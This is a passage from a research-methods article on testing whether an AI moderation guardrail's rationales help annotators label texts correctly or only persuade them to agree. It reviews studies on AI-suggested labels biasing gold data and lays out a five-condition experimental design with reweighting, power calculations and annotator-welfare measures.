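The reference labels also limit what the study can show about accuracy. They came from AllSides, which rates the political leaning of news publishers, and each article received its publisher's rating. A right-leaning newspaper can publish a neutral report, and the extracts averaged only 77 words. A participant who called such an extract "centre" might have been right and still failed to match the label. Two trained researchers who classified the extracts independently matched the labels 90% and 82% of the time, so the labels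 aren't arbitrary. But Wang, Khatiwada and colleagues treat them as a convention and avoid calling a mismatch an error.

### Labels collected with rationales in view

If annotators' labels move towards the guardrail's, those labels can't provide a fair test of the guardrail. In the 100-item example, the guardrail is right 80% of the time. If a developer took the gold labels from one annotator who had read the rationales, the guardrail would score 92%. With the majority label of three such annotators, it would score about 97%. Adding annotators usually improves gold labels, but here it would make the score more misleading.

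Showing annotators only a suggested label can have a similar effect. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) had 410 crowdworkers mark the themes in conversations, mostly about health and vaccines in New York. Five people labelled each passage, and the researchers kept the labels that at least three of them chose. Without suggestions, the crowd chose 40% of the labels that GPT-4 had given. When people saw GPT-4's labels as suggestions, this rose to 81% to 87%.

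GPT-4's F1 score was 0.47 against the unassisted labels and 0.79 against labels made with its text suggestions, even though its answers were the same in both cases. Suggestions can also change the conclusions people draw from the data. The theme "basing decisions on data" was labeled in four passages without suggestions and in 19 with them.

The assisted labels weren't necessarily worse, since the task was subjective and GPT-4 may have found themes that people had overlooked. But a developer who had only the assisted labels couldn't tell whether the model had helped annotators notice more or just persuaded them. The suggestions didn't save time, although annotators in the assisted groups also had to rate them.

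Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2025), in *Arguments that Alter Minds*, provide evidence about rationales themselves. They used multiple-choice questions about everyday life, such as where someone without a car might listen to talk radio in private. GPT-4o wrote arguments for and against a correct and a wrong answer to each question, and people rated how plausible each answer was, from 1 (impossible) to 5 (very likely). The researchers compared these 3,000 ratings with ratings from an earlier study without arguments.

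| Argument shown | Social questions: correct answers | Social questions: wrong answers | General questions: correct answers | General questions: wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.11 | 2.34 | 4.35 | 2.41 |
| For the answer | 3.84 | 2.81 | 3.91 | 2.86 |
| Against the answer | 2.72 | 1.85 | 3.28 | 1.96 |
| Both | 3.36 | 2.39 | 3.70 | 2.24 |

Arguments in favour of an answer made wrong answers seem more plausible and correct answers less plausible. Palta and colleagues suggest that arguing for something obvious makes people doubt that it is obvious. The earlier ratings also came from a separate study, which could account for some of the change. That can't explain the difference between arguments for and against, because the researchers collected both of those sets of ratings in the same way.

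Every kind of argument narrowed the gap between the ratings of correct and wrong answers. On the social questions, the gap was 1.77 points without arguments and about one point or less with them. A guardrail that defends a wrong label also argues, in effect, against the right one. On these questions, wrong answers with an argument in favour scored 2.81, and correct answers with an argument against scored 2.72. Participants rated these answers separately, so we don't know how they would have chosen between them. But if rationales can sway people on questions of common sense, they could also distort gold labels for a difficult moderation policy.

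### How researchers build gold labels from model output

Some recent studies score a model against corrected versions of its own labels. In *How Far Did They Go?* (2026), a study of persuasion by covert AI agents, two annotators checked the cognitive-bias labels that a language model had given to 400 comments. The gold label was the model's label, reversed wherever an annotator marked it as wrong. The paper reports kappa between the model's labels and these gold labels, so unnoticed errors counted as agreement.

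Telling annotators to think independently may not solve the problem. In *Epistemic Policy Divergence in Multi-Turn LLM Contamination* (2026), one person reviewed automatic labels for 120 chatbot responses, with instructions to score each response from its content rather than approve or reject the existing score. Those instructions are better than asking for approval, but the existing scores could still have influenced the new ones.

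Rechecking only the disagreements also favours the model. For *DyMT-ESB* (2026), a test of social bias in chatbots, annotators first labelled responses without help. They then read an AI judge's label and rationale for each case where they had disagreed with it, and often judged the label acceptable. But they didn't revisit cases where they and the judge might have made the same mistake, so the recheck could only make the judge look better. The researchers say the result is not an independent measure of agreement and keep it separate from their main scores.

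Showing annotators a model's labels can save time. In *Divide, Cache, Conquer* (2025), two annotators checked a model's emotion labels for 40 texts, then labelled without seeing the model's answers. Agreement was only slightly lower without the answers, but the work took about 50% longer, so the researchers went back to showing them. The test was too small to rule out that seeing the answers substantially influenced the annotators.

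Models can also find things people miss. In *WhoSaidIt* (2026), annotators labelled what short texts revealed about their speakers, and an expert later reviewed cases where the annotators and a model had disagreed. For several labels, the annotators had missed about half of the examples. One was an Italian sentence meaning "This doesn't look vegetarian!", which they had not labelled "vegetarian". These were disputed cases, so the miss rate for the whole dataset was probably lower. The researchers revealed the model's answers only after annotators had made their own judgments, which kept the benefit of a second look.

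In *When Hate Meets Facts* (2026), a person settled disagreements between human and model labels without knowing which was which. The two labels also appeared in random order. This prevents the judge from deferring to the model or rejecting its answer out of distrust. Hiding the source would be harder with rationales, because the writing style may reveal that a model wrote them.

Berger and colleagues suggest another procedure. A person and an AI judge each case separately, and if they disagree, a second person who hasn't seen the AI's answer decides. In simulations, this was 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points more accurate on each of the ten datasets than showing people the AI's advice. It needed the second person in 22% to 49% of cases.

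Gold labels made this way would still overstate the AI's accuracy. When the first person makes the same mistake as the AI, nobody checks it, and people and AI systems often find the same cases hard. Even when the first person disagreed with the AI and the AI was wrong, the second person sided with the AI 53% of the time. To test a guardrail, annotators need to label every item without its help, including those where it seems obviously right.

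### When annotators reasonably disagree

An item may not have one correct label, even when annotators label it independently. Annotators can settle a disagreement about the Linux question by learning what a child process is, but they may still disagree about whether a joke is demeaning when they know the same facts, because they read the policy differently.

Disagreement among annotators affects any estimate of how often a guardrail is wrong. *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics* (2025) compared three language models with human annotators on four tasks. The best predictor of whether a model agreed with an annotator was how much the annotators disagreed among themselves. Many of a guardrail's apparent mistakes may therefore be on items that people disagree about.

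In the 100-item example, suppose that experts are evenly split on 10 of the guardrail's 20 wrong labels, and that the researchers decide to count those 10 as correct. The annotators' judgments stay the same, but the guardrail is now right on 90 items. Accuracy becomes 68 + 4 + 6 = 78% with labels alone and 76 + 8 + 2 = 86% with rationales. Reclassifying 10 debatable items has made rationales appear to raise accuracy by eight points, when before they made no difference.

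Under prescriptive labelling, the organisation that wrote the policy can decide such cases and explain its decision. A label is then correct if it matches that decision, whether or not most annotators would have agreed. The organisation should decide before it sees the guardrail's rationale.

Researchers can also use the majority label, but *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), a study of hate speech on TikTok, points out that this penalises a classifier whose threshold differs from that of most annotators. As a partial remedy, the study also used soft labels, which record the share of annotators who chose each label. If 60 of 100 unaided annotators call a joke unsafe, its soft label is 0.6. A guardrail that gives the joke a 0.6 probability of being unsafe then scores better than one that gives it a probability near 0 or 1.

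Soft labels can show that rationales changed annotators' judgments, but not whether they improved them. Suppose 90 of 100 annotators call a joke unsafe after reading a rationale. They might have learned about a slur they didn't recognise, which would make their labels more accurate. Or they might have adopted the guardrail's reading of an ambiguous phrase. In that case the guardrail's view would replace a real difference of opinion, and the higher agreement would make the labels look more reliable.

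## How to design a study that separates help from persuasion

The protocol below tests whether a guardrail's rationales help annotators label texts correctly or only persuade them to agree.

### Five conditions

Every annotator reads a text and the policy, then labels the text. The researchers randomly assign annotators to five conditions, which differ in what else is on the screen.

| Condition | Added to the text and policy | Compare with | What the difference measures |
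|---|---|---|---|
| No help | Nothing | – | – |
| Label only | The guardrail's label | No help | The effect of seeing a label |
| Rationale | The label and the guardrail's rationale | Label only | The rationale's usefulness |
| Policy text | The label and a passage, as long as the rationale, that restates the relevant rule | Rationale | The effect of the rationale's remarks about this particular text |
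| Both sides | The label and an argument for each answer, together as long as the rationale | Rationale | The effect of giving half the space to the opposing case |

The comparison between the rationale and label-only conditions matters most, because it separates the rationale's effect from the label's, which *BiasX* could not do. A team that can run only two conditions should choose these.

The policy text is included because extra words can change people's answers even when they contain nothing useful. *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) reviews experiments with such "placebic" explanations, including one in which they made people much more likely to agree with an AI classifier. In *Quality Without Usefulness*, Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) had language models read explanations of energy forecasts. The explanations made the models more confident but not more accurate, and the researchers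 attribute the extra confidence to the presence of text rather than its content.

For the Linux question, the policy text might define violence against minors and list what the rule covers, without mentioning child processes. If a rationale that defines "child process" leads more annotators to overrule the flag than the policy text does, the definition probably caused the difference. When the guardrail's label is "safe", the policy text should restate the rule that the text being judged comes closest to breaking. Whoever picks the rule should not know the gold label.

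### How much there is to gain

In *Explanations are a Means to an End*, Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025) argue that an explanation is valuable only to the extent that it improves decisions. They define three quantities that researchers can estimate in turn.

The theoretic value is the most anyone could gain by using all the information in a case. If half of the texts are unsafe, a person who reads nothing can score 50% by guessing. A perfect reader of the text and policy scores 100%, so the theoretic value is 50 percentage points. It depends on the task and is the same for any rationale.

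The human-complementary value is the value left in the information after people have used it as well as they can on their own. Suppose annotators who see only the label score 75%, with errors equally common in both directions. An ideal reader who saw only their answers could do no better than copy them, so 25 points remain.

The behavioral value of a guardrail's rationales is their usefulness, measured by how much they actually improve people's judgments. If rationales raise accuracy from 75% to 80%, their behavioral value is 5 points, a fifth of the possible 25-point gain.

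Guo, Ustun and Hullman also prove that an explanation adds nothing for an ideal reader who already has the text and the AI's answer, because the model produced the explanation from those two. But their ideal reader, unlike a real annotator, knows how every feature of a text relates to the right label, including what "child process" implies.

They recommend a pilot without explanations, to see how much room people have to improve. In their reanalysis of two earlier studies, people were poor at spotting fake hotel reviews on their own, and highlighting the words that had influenced the classifier raised their accuracy by 10 points. But when people judged whether product reviews were positive or negative, explanations changed their accuracy by between −2 and +1 points on the two sets of reviews, because the explanations contained little that people had not already used. In the hotel study, highlighting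 random words raised accuracy by 7 points, which also supports including a policy text.

The pilot for a guardrail study should use the label-only condition. If annotators already judge 97% of the texts correctly, the researchers need harder texts or a different question, such as whether rationales save time.

### Texts, gold labels and real mistakes

At least three policy specialists should label every candidate text independently before anyone runs the guardrail on it. They should then discuss their disagreements and set aside the texts on which they still differ. The remaining texts will be more clear-cut than those in a real moderation queue, but annotators' accuracy means little without agreed labels to compare against.

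Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues made the opposite choice in *Who Goes First?* (2022), a study of 19 veterinary radiologists. They favoured X-rays on which earlier experts had agreed least, because they expected AI advice to have more influence on hard cases. Chance-corrected agreement among those earlier experts was only 0.44, so some of the gold labels were probably debatable.

The guardrail then labels all the texts, and the researchers include more of its mistakes than a random sample would contain. These should be the guardrail's own mistakes, as in the study by Cohen and colleagues, because a model's explanations may differ when it has to justify an assigned answer.

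If a guardrail is right 90% of the time, specialists must label about 1,500 texts to find 150 real mistakes. Adding 150 randomly chosen correct labels gives a pool of 300 texts in which half of the guardrail's labels are wrong. Each half should contain as many "safe" labels as "unsafe" ones, or annotators could learn that one of the labels is usually a mistake. If most of the guardrail's mistakes are false alarms, specialists will need to label more texts to find enough missed harms.

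It takes less work to choose texts on which the guardrail has low confidence. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) found that an AI was wrong on 76 of 122 items on which it had low confidence. But Chegini and colleagues found that reasoning guardrails often make mistakes with near-certainty. A sample of low-confidence labels would leave out those mistakes, whose rationales may be the most persuasive.

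A study that selects the guardrail's apparent errors will also select texts that the specialists mislabelled. Suppose 2% of the final gold labels are wrong. Of the 1,350 texts that the guardrail labelled correctly, 27 will then look like guardrail errors, alongside 147 of its 150 real errors. The guardrail would be right in about 16% of the apparent errors, and in those cases the study would mark annotators wrong for accepting a good rationale. A second group of specialists should therefore recheck all the apparent errors, mixed with an equal number of apparently correct labels, without seeing the guardrail's output or the first group's answers.

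### From a half-wrong sample to a working guardrail

Including so many errors gives researchers enough data on wrong labels, but the overall accuracy no longer matches what a company would see. Researchers can correct for this by reweighting. If *q* is the share of labels that the guardrail gets right in use, then

accuracy in use = *q* × accuracy on correct labels + (1 − *q*) × accuracy on wrong labels

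Here are invented results for a guardrail that is right 90% of the time.

| Annotators' accuracy | Label only | Rationale | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the guardrail was right | 84% | 92% | +8 |
| When the guardrail was wrong | 46% | 34% | −12 |
| In the half-wrong sample | 65% | 63% | −2 |
| Reweighted to 90% right | 80.2% | 86.2% | +6 |

The last row comes from 0.9 × 84 + 0.1 × 46 = 80.2 and 0.9 × 92 + 0.1 × 34 = 86.2. The same rationales lower accuracy by 2 points in the study and would raise it by 6 points in use. With these figures, rationales raise overall accuracy whenever the guardrail is right more than 60% of the time.

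Accuracy in the half-wrong sample is still the better main outcome. An annotator who accepts every label scores 50% on this sample, so a rationale can't raise the score just by making people agree more. Reweighted accuracy can rise for that reason alone. It is also less precise, with a variance about 1.64 times as large (0.9² / 0.5 + 0.1² / 0.5), because it depends mostly on half of the judgments. Researchers should report it as a second result, using a *q* chosen in advance. For moderators who see only flagged posts, *q* should be the share of flags that are right.

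Reweighting assumes that annotators would treat each label the same way if errors were rarer, but they may not. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026), 577 people watched an AI tool attempt ten diagrams and fail at one, three or five of them. They then bid for the chance to use the tool on tasks that paid 50 cents each if it succeeded. The average bid was 27 cents after one failure, 24 after three and 21 after five.

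Those participants learned about each failure, whereas annotators who get no feedback will miss some of the guardrail's mistakes. But people can notice errors themselves. Some Snapchat moderators in the study by Calabrese and colleagues complained about inaccurate explanations, although 80% of them were correct. Annotators who see many bad labels may stop reading the rationales, and a study would then underestimate how much the rationales help and how much they persuade.

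A smaller side study can check for this, using only the label-only and rationale conditions, with 3 wrong labels in every 30. If annotators accept wrong labels about as often as in the main study, reweighting is reasonable. If they accept them far more often, the side study is the better guide to what would happen in use. It can't replace the main study because, with 90 annotators per condition, it would produce only 270 judgments of wrong labels per condition, enough to detect a difference of about 13 points. The main study would produce 1,350, enough to detect a difference of about 7 points.

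### What annotators know and earn

Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024) argue in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions* that researchers can call participants' decisions flawed only if the participants had enough information to find the best decision. They examined 39 studies that drew such conclusions about AI-assisted decisions, and only 10 met this standard.

Annotators should therefore know that the correct label is the one the policy specialists would give, even if the annotators themselves disagree with the policy. They should also know how many of the texts are unsafe, how often the guardrail's label is wrong and how the researchers will score their answers.

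Annotators who are told that half of the labels are wrong have no reason to follow a label by itself, so they will probably trust the guardrail less than moderators do at work. If rationales still persuade them to accept wrong labels, that is strong evidence of persuasion, but finding no such effect would be weaker evidence that rationales don't persuade moderators. The side study helps here too, because researchers can truthfully tell its annotators that the guardrail is right 90% of the time.

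Hullman and colleagues add that researchers should pay participants by the same rule they use to score them. The simplest rule is a fixed bonus, such as 10 cents, for each correct label. If a company considers missing a threat five times as bad as removing a harmless joke, both the bonus and the analysis need to reflect that. Otherwise annotators will work towards a different goal from the one the researchers measure.

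Bonuses also change how people use AI. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), bonuses made people with AI advice more accurate, because they overrode the advice more often. A study that pays bonuses may therefore find less overreliance than there would be in a workplace that pays by the hour. People also expressed less doubt when they had advice. In one experiment, participants without a bonus declined to answer 35% of the time without advice and 1% of the time with it. After choosing a label, annotators should be able to tick a box to say they would ask a colleague, as Fogliato and colleagues' radiologists could.

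### Whether to ask for a first judgment

Researchers can show annotators the guardrail model's label and rationale from the start, or ask for their own answer first and let them revise it after seeing the model's output. Asking first shows who changed their mind, but it can also change how annotators respond to the model.

Fogliato and colleagues compared radiologists who recorded a provisional diagnosis before seeing the AI's advice with radiologists who saw the advice from the start. Those who recorded a diagnosis first rarely revised it, and they agreed with the AI less often, both when the AI was right and when it was wrong. They took about as long as the others but found the AI less useful.

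In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024), 150 people judged three criminal cases with help from a fictional AI, which was wrong about the last one. Of those who judged that case before seeing the AI's assessment, 66.2% were right, compared with 36.8% of those who saw the assessment first. After the first group saw the assessment and could change their answers, only 43.2% of them were right, against 34.2% of the other group, and the difference was no longer significant.

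In *Thinking Twice*, Hussein Keke, Eisenhardt and Meske (2026) report a larger benefit. Their 130 participants worked on two well-known brain teasers. The average score was 66.7% for those who could answer before getting help from ChatGPT and 48.8% for those who had its help from the start. But ChatGPT's answers were always right, so the experiment can't show whether answering first protects people from bad advice. The group that answered first also asked for help about twice as often.

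The main study should show annotators each text and the guardrail's output together, because moderators usually see a flag along with the post. To measure each annotator's ability, the researchers can first have everyone label the same ten texts without help. These should be different from the test texts, so that nobody has committed to an answer before seeing the guardrail's.

A separate experiment could study how people change their minds by asking annotators for a judgment before they see the guardrail's. The evidence would be clear only where the annotator and the guardrail initially disagree. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out that when the two already agree, researchers can't tell whether the person relied on the AI. These first judgments can also show who resists advice. In Cohen and colleagues' puzzle experiment, each extra point of initial confidence on a five-point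 scale cut the odds of switching to the AI's answer by about 42%.

### Crowdworkers and professional moderators

Crowdworkers are easier to recruit in large numbers, but they have only just learned the policy and may gain more from a reminder of it than professionals would. Professionals may also have fixed ways of working. *From Evidence to Decision* cites research in which experts who made their own judgment first made little use of AI advice, even when the AI was more accurate. A company that wants to help its moderators therefore needs to run the study with moderators and get gold labels from the people who interpret its policy.

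Each crowdworker should see only one condition. Otherwise, someone who learns what a child process is from a rationale will still know it in the label-only condition, which would make the rationales look less useful than they are. A bad rationale could also make people suspicious of later labels.

Moderators are scarce, so each should work in several conditions, with different texts in each and the order varied between people. This matters most for measuring speed. In Calabrese and colleagues' study, the fastest moderator averaged 6.58 seconds per post without explanations and the slowest averaged 45.03. If different people worked in each condition, that difference could hide a saving of one or two seconds. Calabrese and colleagues also left out the first 20 posts in each condition to let moderators adjust.

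### Time limits and reading checks

A strict time limit would disadvantage the rationale condition. Reading a 60-word rationale takes about 14 seconds, so a 20-second limit would leave about 6 seconds for the text. But with no limit, annotators may check rationales more carefully than busy moderators can. The main study should record time without restricting it, and a follow-up could give annotators a fixed total time for a batch of texts.

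Researchers also need to know whether annotators read the rationales. In *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), participants had to pick out the features that the AI had highlighted before making their final decision. This encourages careful reading, but it also makes people pay more attention than they would at work. A less intrusive check is to choose three texts at random and, after the annotator has labeled each one, ask what was in the rationale. Annotators in the other conditions should answer similar questions about the text itself.

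Annotators who fail these questions should stay in the main analysis. The rationale may have caused them to skim, and the study should measure whether annotators ignore rationales. Exclusions can also make the groups less comparable. Hussein Keke and colleagues removed 20 of their 150 participants, mostly for giving inconsistent accounts of whether they had used ChatGPT. That left 50 people in the group without AI, but only 41 and 39 in the groups with it.

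Online participants might also ask a chatbot for the answers. Anthis and colleagues blocked pasting into their study, but that wouldn't help in a labelling task, which requires no typing. Researchers can instead block copying and record when someone leaves the page.

### Protecting annotators

The texts may include threats, slurs and descriptions of abuse. *BiasX* warned crowdworkers before the task, obtained ethics board approval and paid fair wages. A new study should also describe the kinds of harm in advance and leave out the most extreme material, which is usually easy to label and so adds little to the results.

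Annotators should be able to skip any text or leave early without losing their basic pay. The bonus should depend on the share of completed texts they label correctly, so that it doesn't push them to read texts that upset them. Since annotators might skip more texts in one condition than another, the researchers should report how many they skipped in each.

Nguyen and colleagues found that explanations can affect distress, so researchers should ask annotators about it before and after the task, and stop a condition if it is clearly causing harm. At the end, they should tell annotators which labels and rationales were wrong, so that nobody leaves believing a convincing but false rationale.

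### The analysis plan

Before collecting data, the researchers should publish their main outcome, their rules for excluding participants and the smallest difference they consider important. The main outcome is the difference in accuracy between the rationale and label-only conditions in the half-wrong sample. The other comparisons are secondary and need a correction for multiple tests, because each is another chance of a false positive.

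The analysis should use a mixed model, which allows for differences between annotators and between texts:

log odds of a correct label = *b*₀ + *b*₁*R* + *b*₂*W* + *b*₃*RW* + annotator + text + *R* × text

*R* is 1 if the annotator saw a rationale and 0 if they saw only the label. *W* is 1 if the guardrail's label was wrong and 0 if it was right. The effect of a rationale on accuracy is *b*₁ when the label is right and *b*₁ + *b*₃ when it is wrong. The "annotator" term accounts for some people being more accurate than others, and the "text" term for some texts being harder. The last term lets the rationale's effect vary from text to text. The researchers can then convert the results to percentages.

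Studies should always report results separately for the guardrail's correct and wrong labels, because a single average can hide a difference between them. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, showing people the AI's top two answers raised their accuracy on items the AI had got right but did not meaningfully raise it on items the AI had got wrong.

A result that isn't statistically significant doesn't prove that explanations have no effect. Lukassen and colleagues dealt with this by defining a range of effects too small to matter, roughly 5 percentage points either way. They would have concluded that an explanation made no practical difference only if its effect had at least a 95% probability of lying inside this range. For one comparison, the probability was 34.8%, so the effect remained uncertain.

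### How many annotators

Explanations usually improve decisions only slightly, if at all. Guo, Ustun and Hullman cite a review of 370 studies, which found that adding an explanation did not significantly improve decisions on average. The study should therefore be large enough to detect a modest improvement in accuracy, such as from 75% to 80%.

If every judgment were independent, the number needed in each condition would be

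*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

The 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% significance level, and the 0.84 to 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists. With *p*₁ = 0.75 and *p*₂ = 0.80, this gives 7.84 × 0.3475 / 0.0025, or about 1,090 judgments.

But judgments by the same person are not independent, because a careful annotator tends to be right on many texts. The intraclass correlation measures how alike one person's judgments are, from 0 for no more alike than anyone else's to 1 for identical. If each annotator judges 30 texts and this correlation is 0.05, the number of judgments must rise by a factor of

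1 + (30 − 1) × 0.05 = 2.45

That makes about 2,670 judgments, or 90 annotators, per condition, and 450 annotators across all five conditions. The correlation of 0.05 is a guess that the pilot should check. If it were 0.10, each condition would need 142 annotators.

Having each person work in both conditions would reduce these numbers, because differences in ability would cancel out. If rationales affected everyone equally, about 35 moderators judging 30 texts in each condition would be enough to compare rationales with labels alone. In practice the study would need more moderators, since some will benefit more than others.

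### How many texts

The calculation above covers only the texts in the study. To draw conclusions about other texts, researchers also need to include enough texts in the study. A rationale might help a lot on the Linux question, do nothing for an obvious threat and mislead people about a sarcastic joke. With few texts, the average effect depends heavily on which ones the researchers happened to choose.

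Suppose the effect of rationales varies between texts with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. With 30 texts, the average effect has a standard error of 15 / √30 = 2.7 points from the choice of texts alone. Recruiting more annotators would not reduce this error, so even with an unlimited number of them, the study would have only about a 45% chance of detecting a true average effect of 5 points. With 90 annotators per condition, the chance would be about 33%.

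If each annotator instead judges 30 texts drawn at random from the pool of 300, the standard error from the choice of texts falls to 0.9 points. Power is then about 72% with 90 annotators per condition and reaches 80% with about 117. With 117 annotators, each text would get about 12 judgments per condition.

*BiasX* collected more than 13,000 judgments, but on only 30 posts, because its researchers said suitable hard examples and good explanations were difficult to produce. The study therefore provides strong evidence about those posts and much weaker evidence about others. Palod and colleagues compromised by having everyone judge the same four problems, plus four others drawn at random. The shared problems allow direct comparisons between groups, while the random ones make the results less dependent on a few chosen problems.

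### Reading the results

The table below compares annotators who saw rationales with those who saw only labels. "Same" means the data rule out any difference large enough to matter, and an inconclusive result doesn't fit any row. Establishing "same" takes a larger study. With 90 annotators per condition, the 95% interval for wrong labels would extend about 5 points either way, and narrowing that to 3 points would take about 240 annotators per condition.

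Where rationales help, the researchers should also check whether the policy-text condition produced the same gain. If it did, annotators probably benefited from a reminder of the rule, and the company could show them the rule instead of the rationale.

| Correct labels accepted | Wrong labels overruled | Time per text | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same or more | More | Any | Help |
| More | Same | Any | Help with confirming correct labels, but not with catching mistakes |
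| Same or more | Fewer | Any | Persuasion, even if reweighted accuracy rises |
| Fewer | More | Any | General distrust of the guardrail, unless accuracy in the half-wrong sample also rises |
| Same | Same | Shorter | Time saved |
| Same | Same | Same or longer | No effect on labels, and a cost if annotators take longer |
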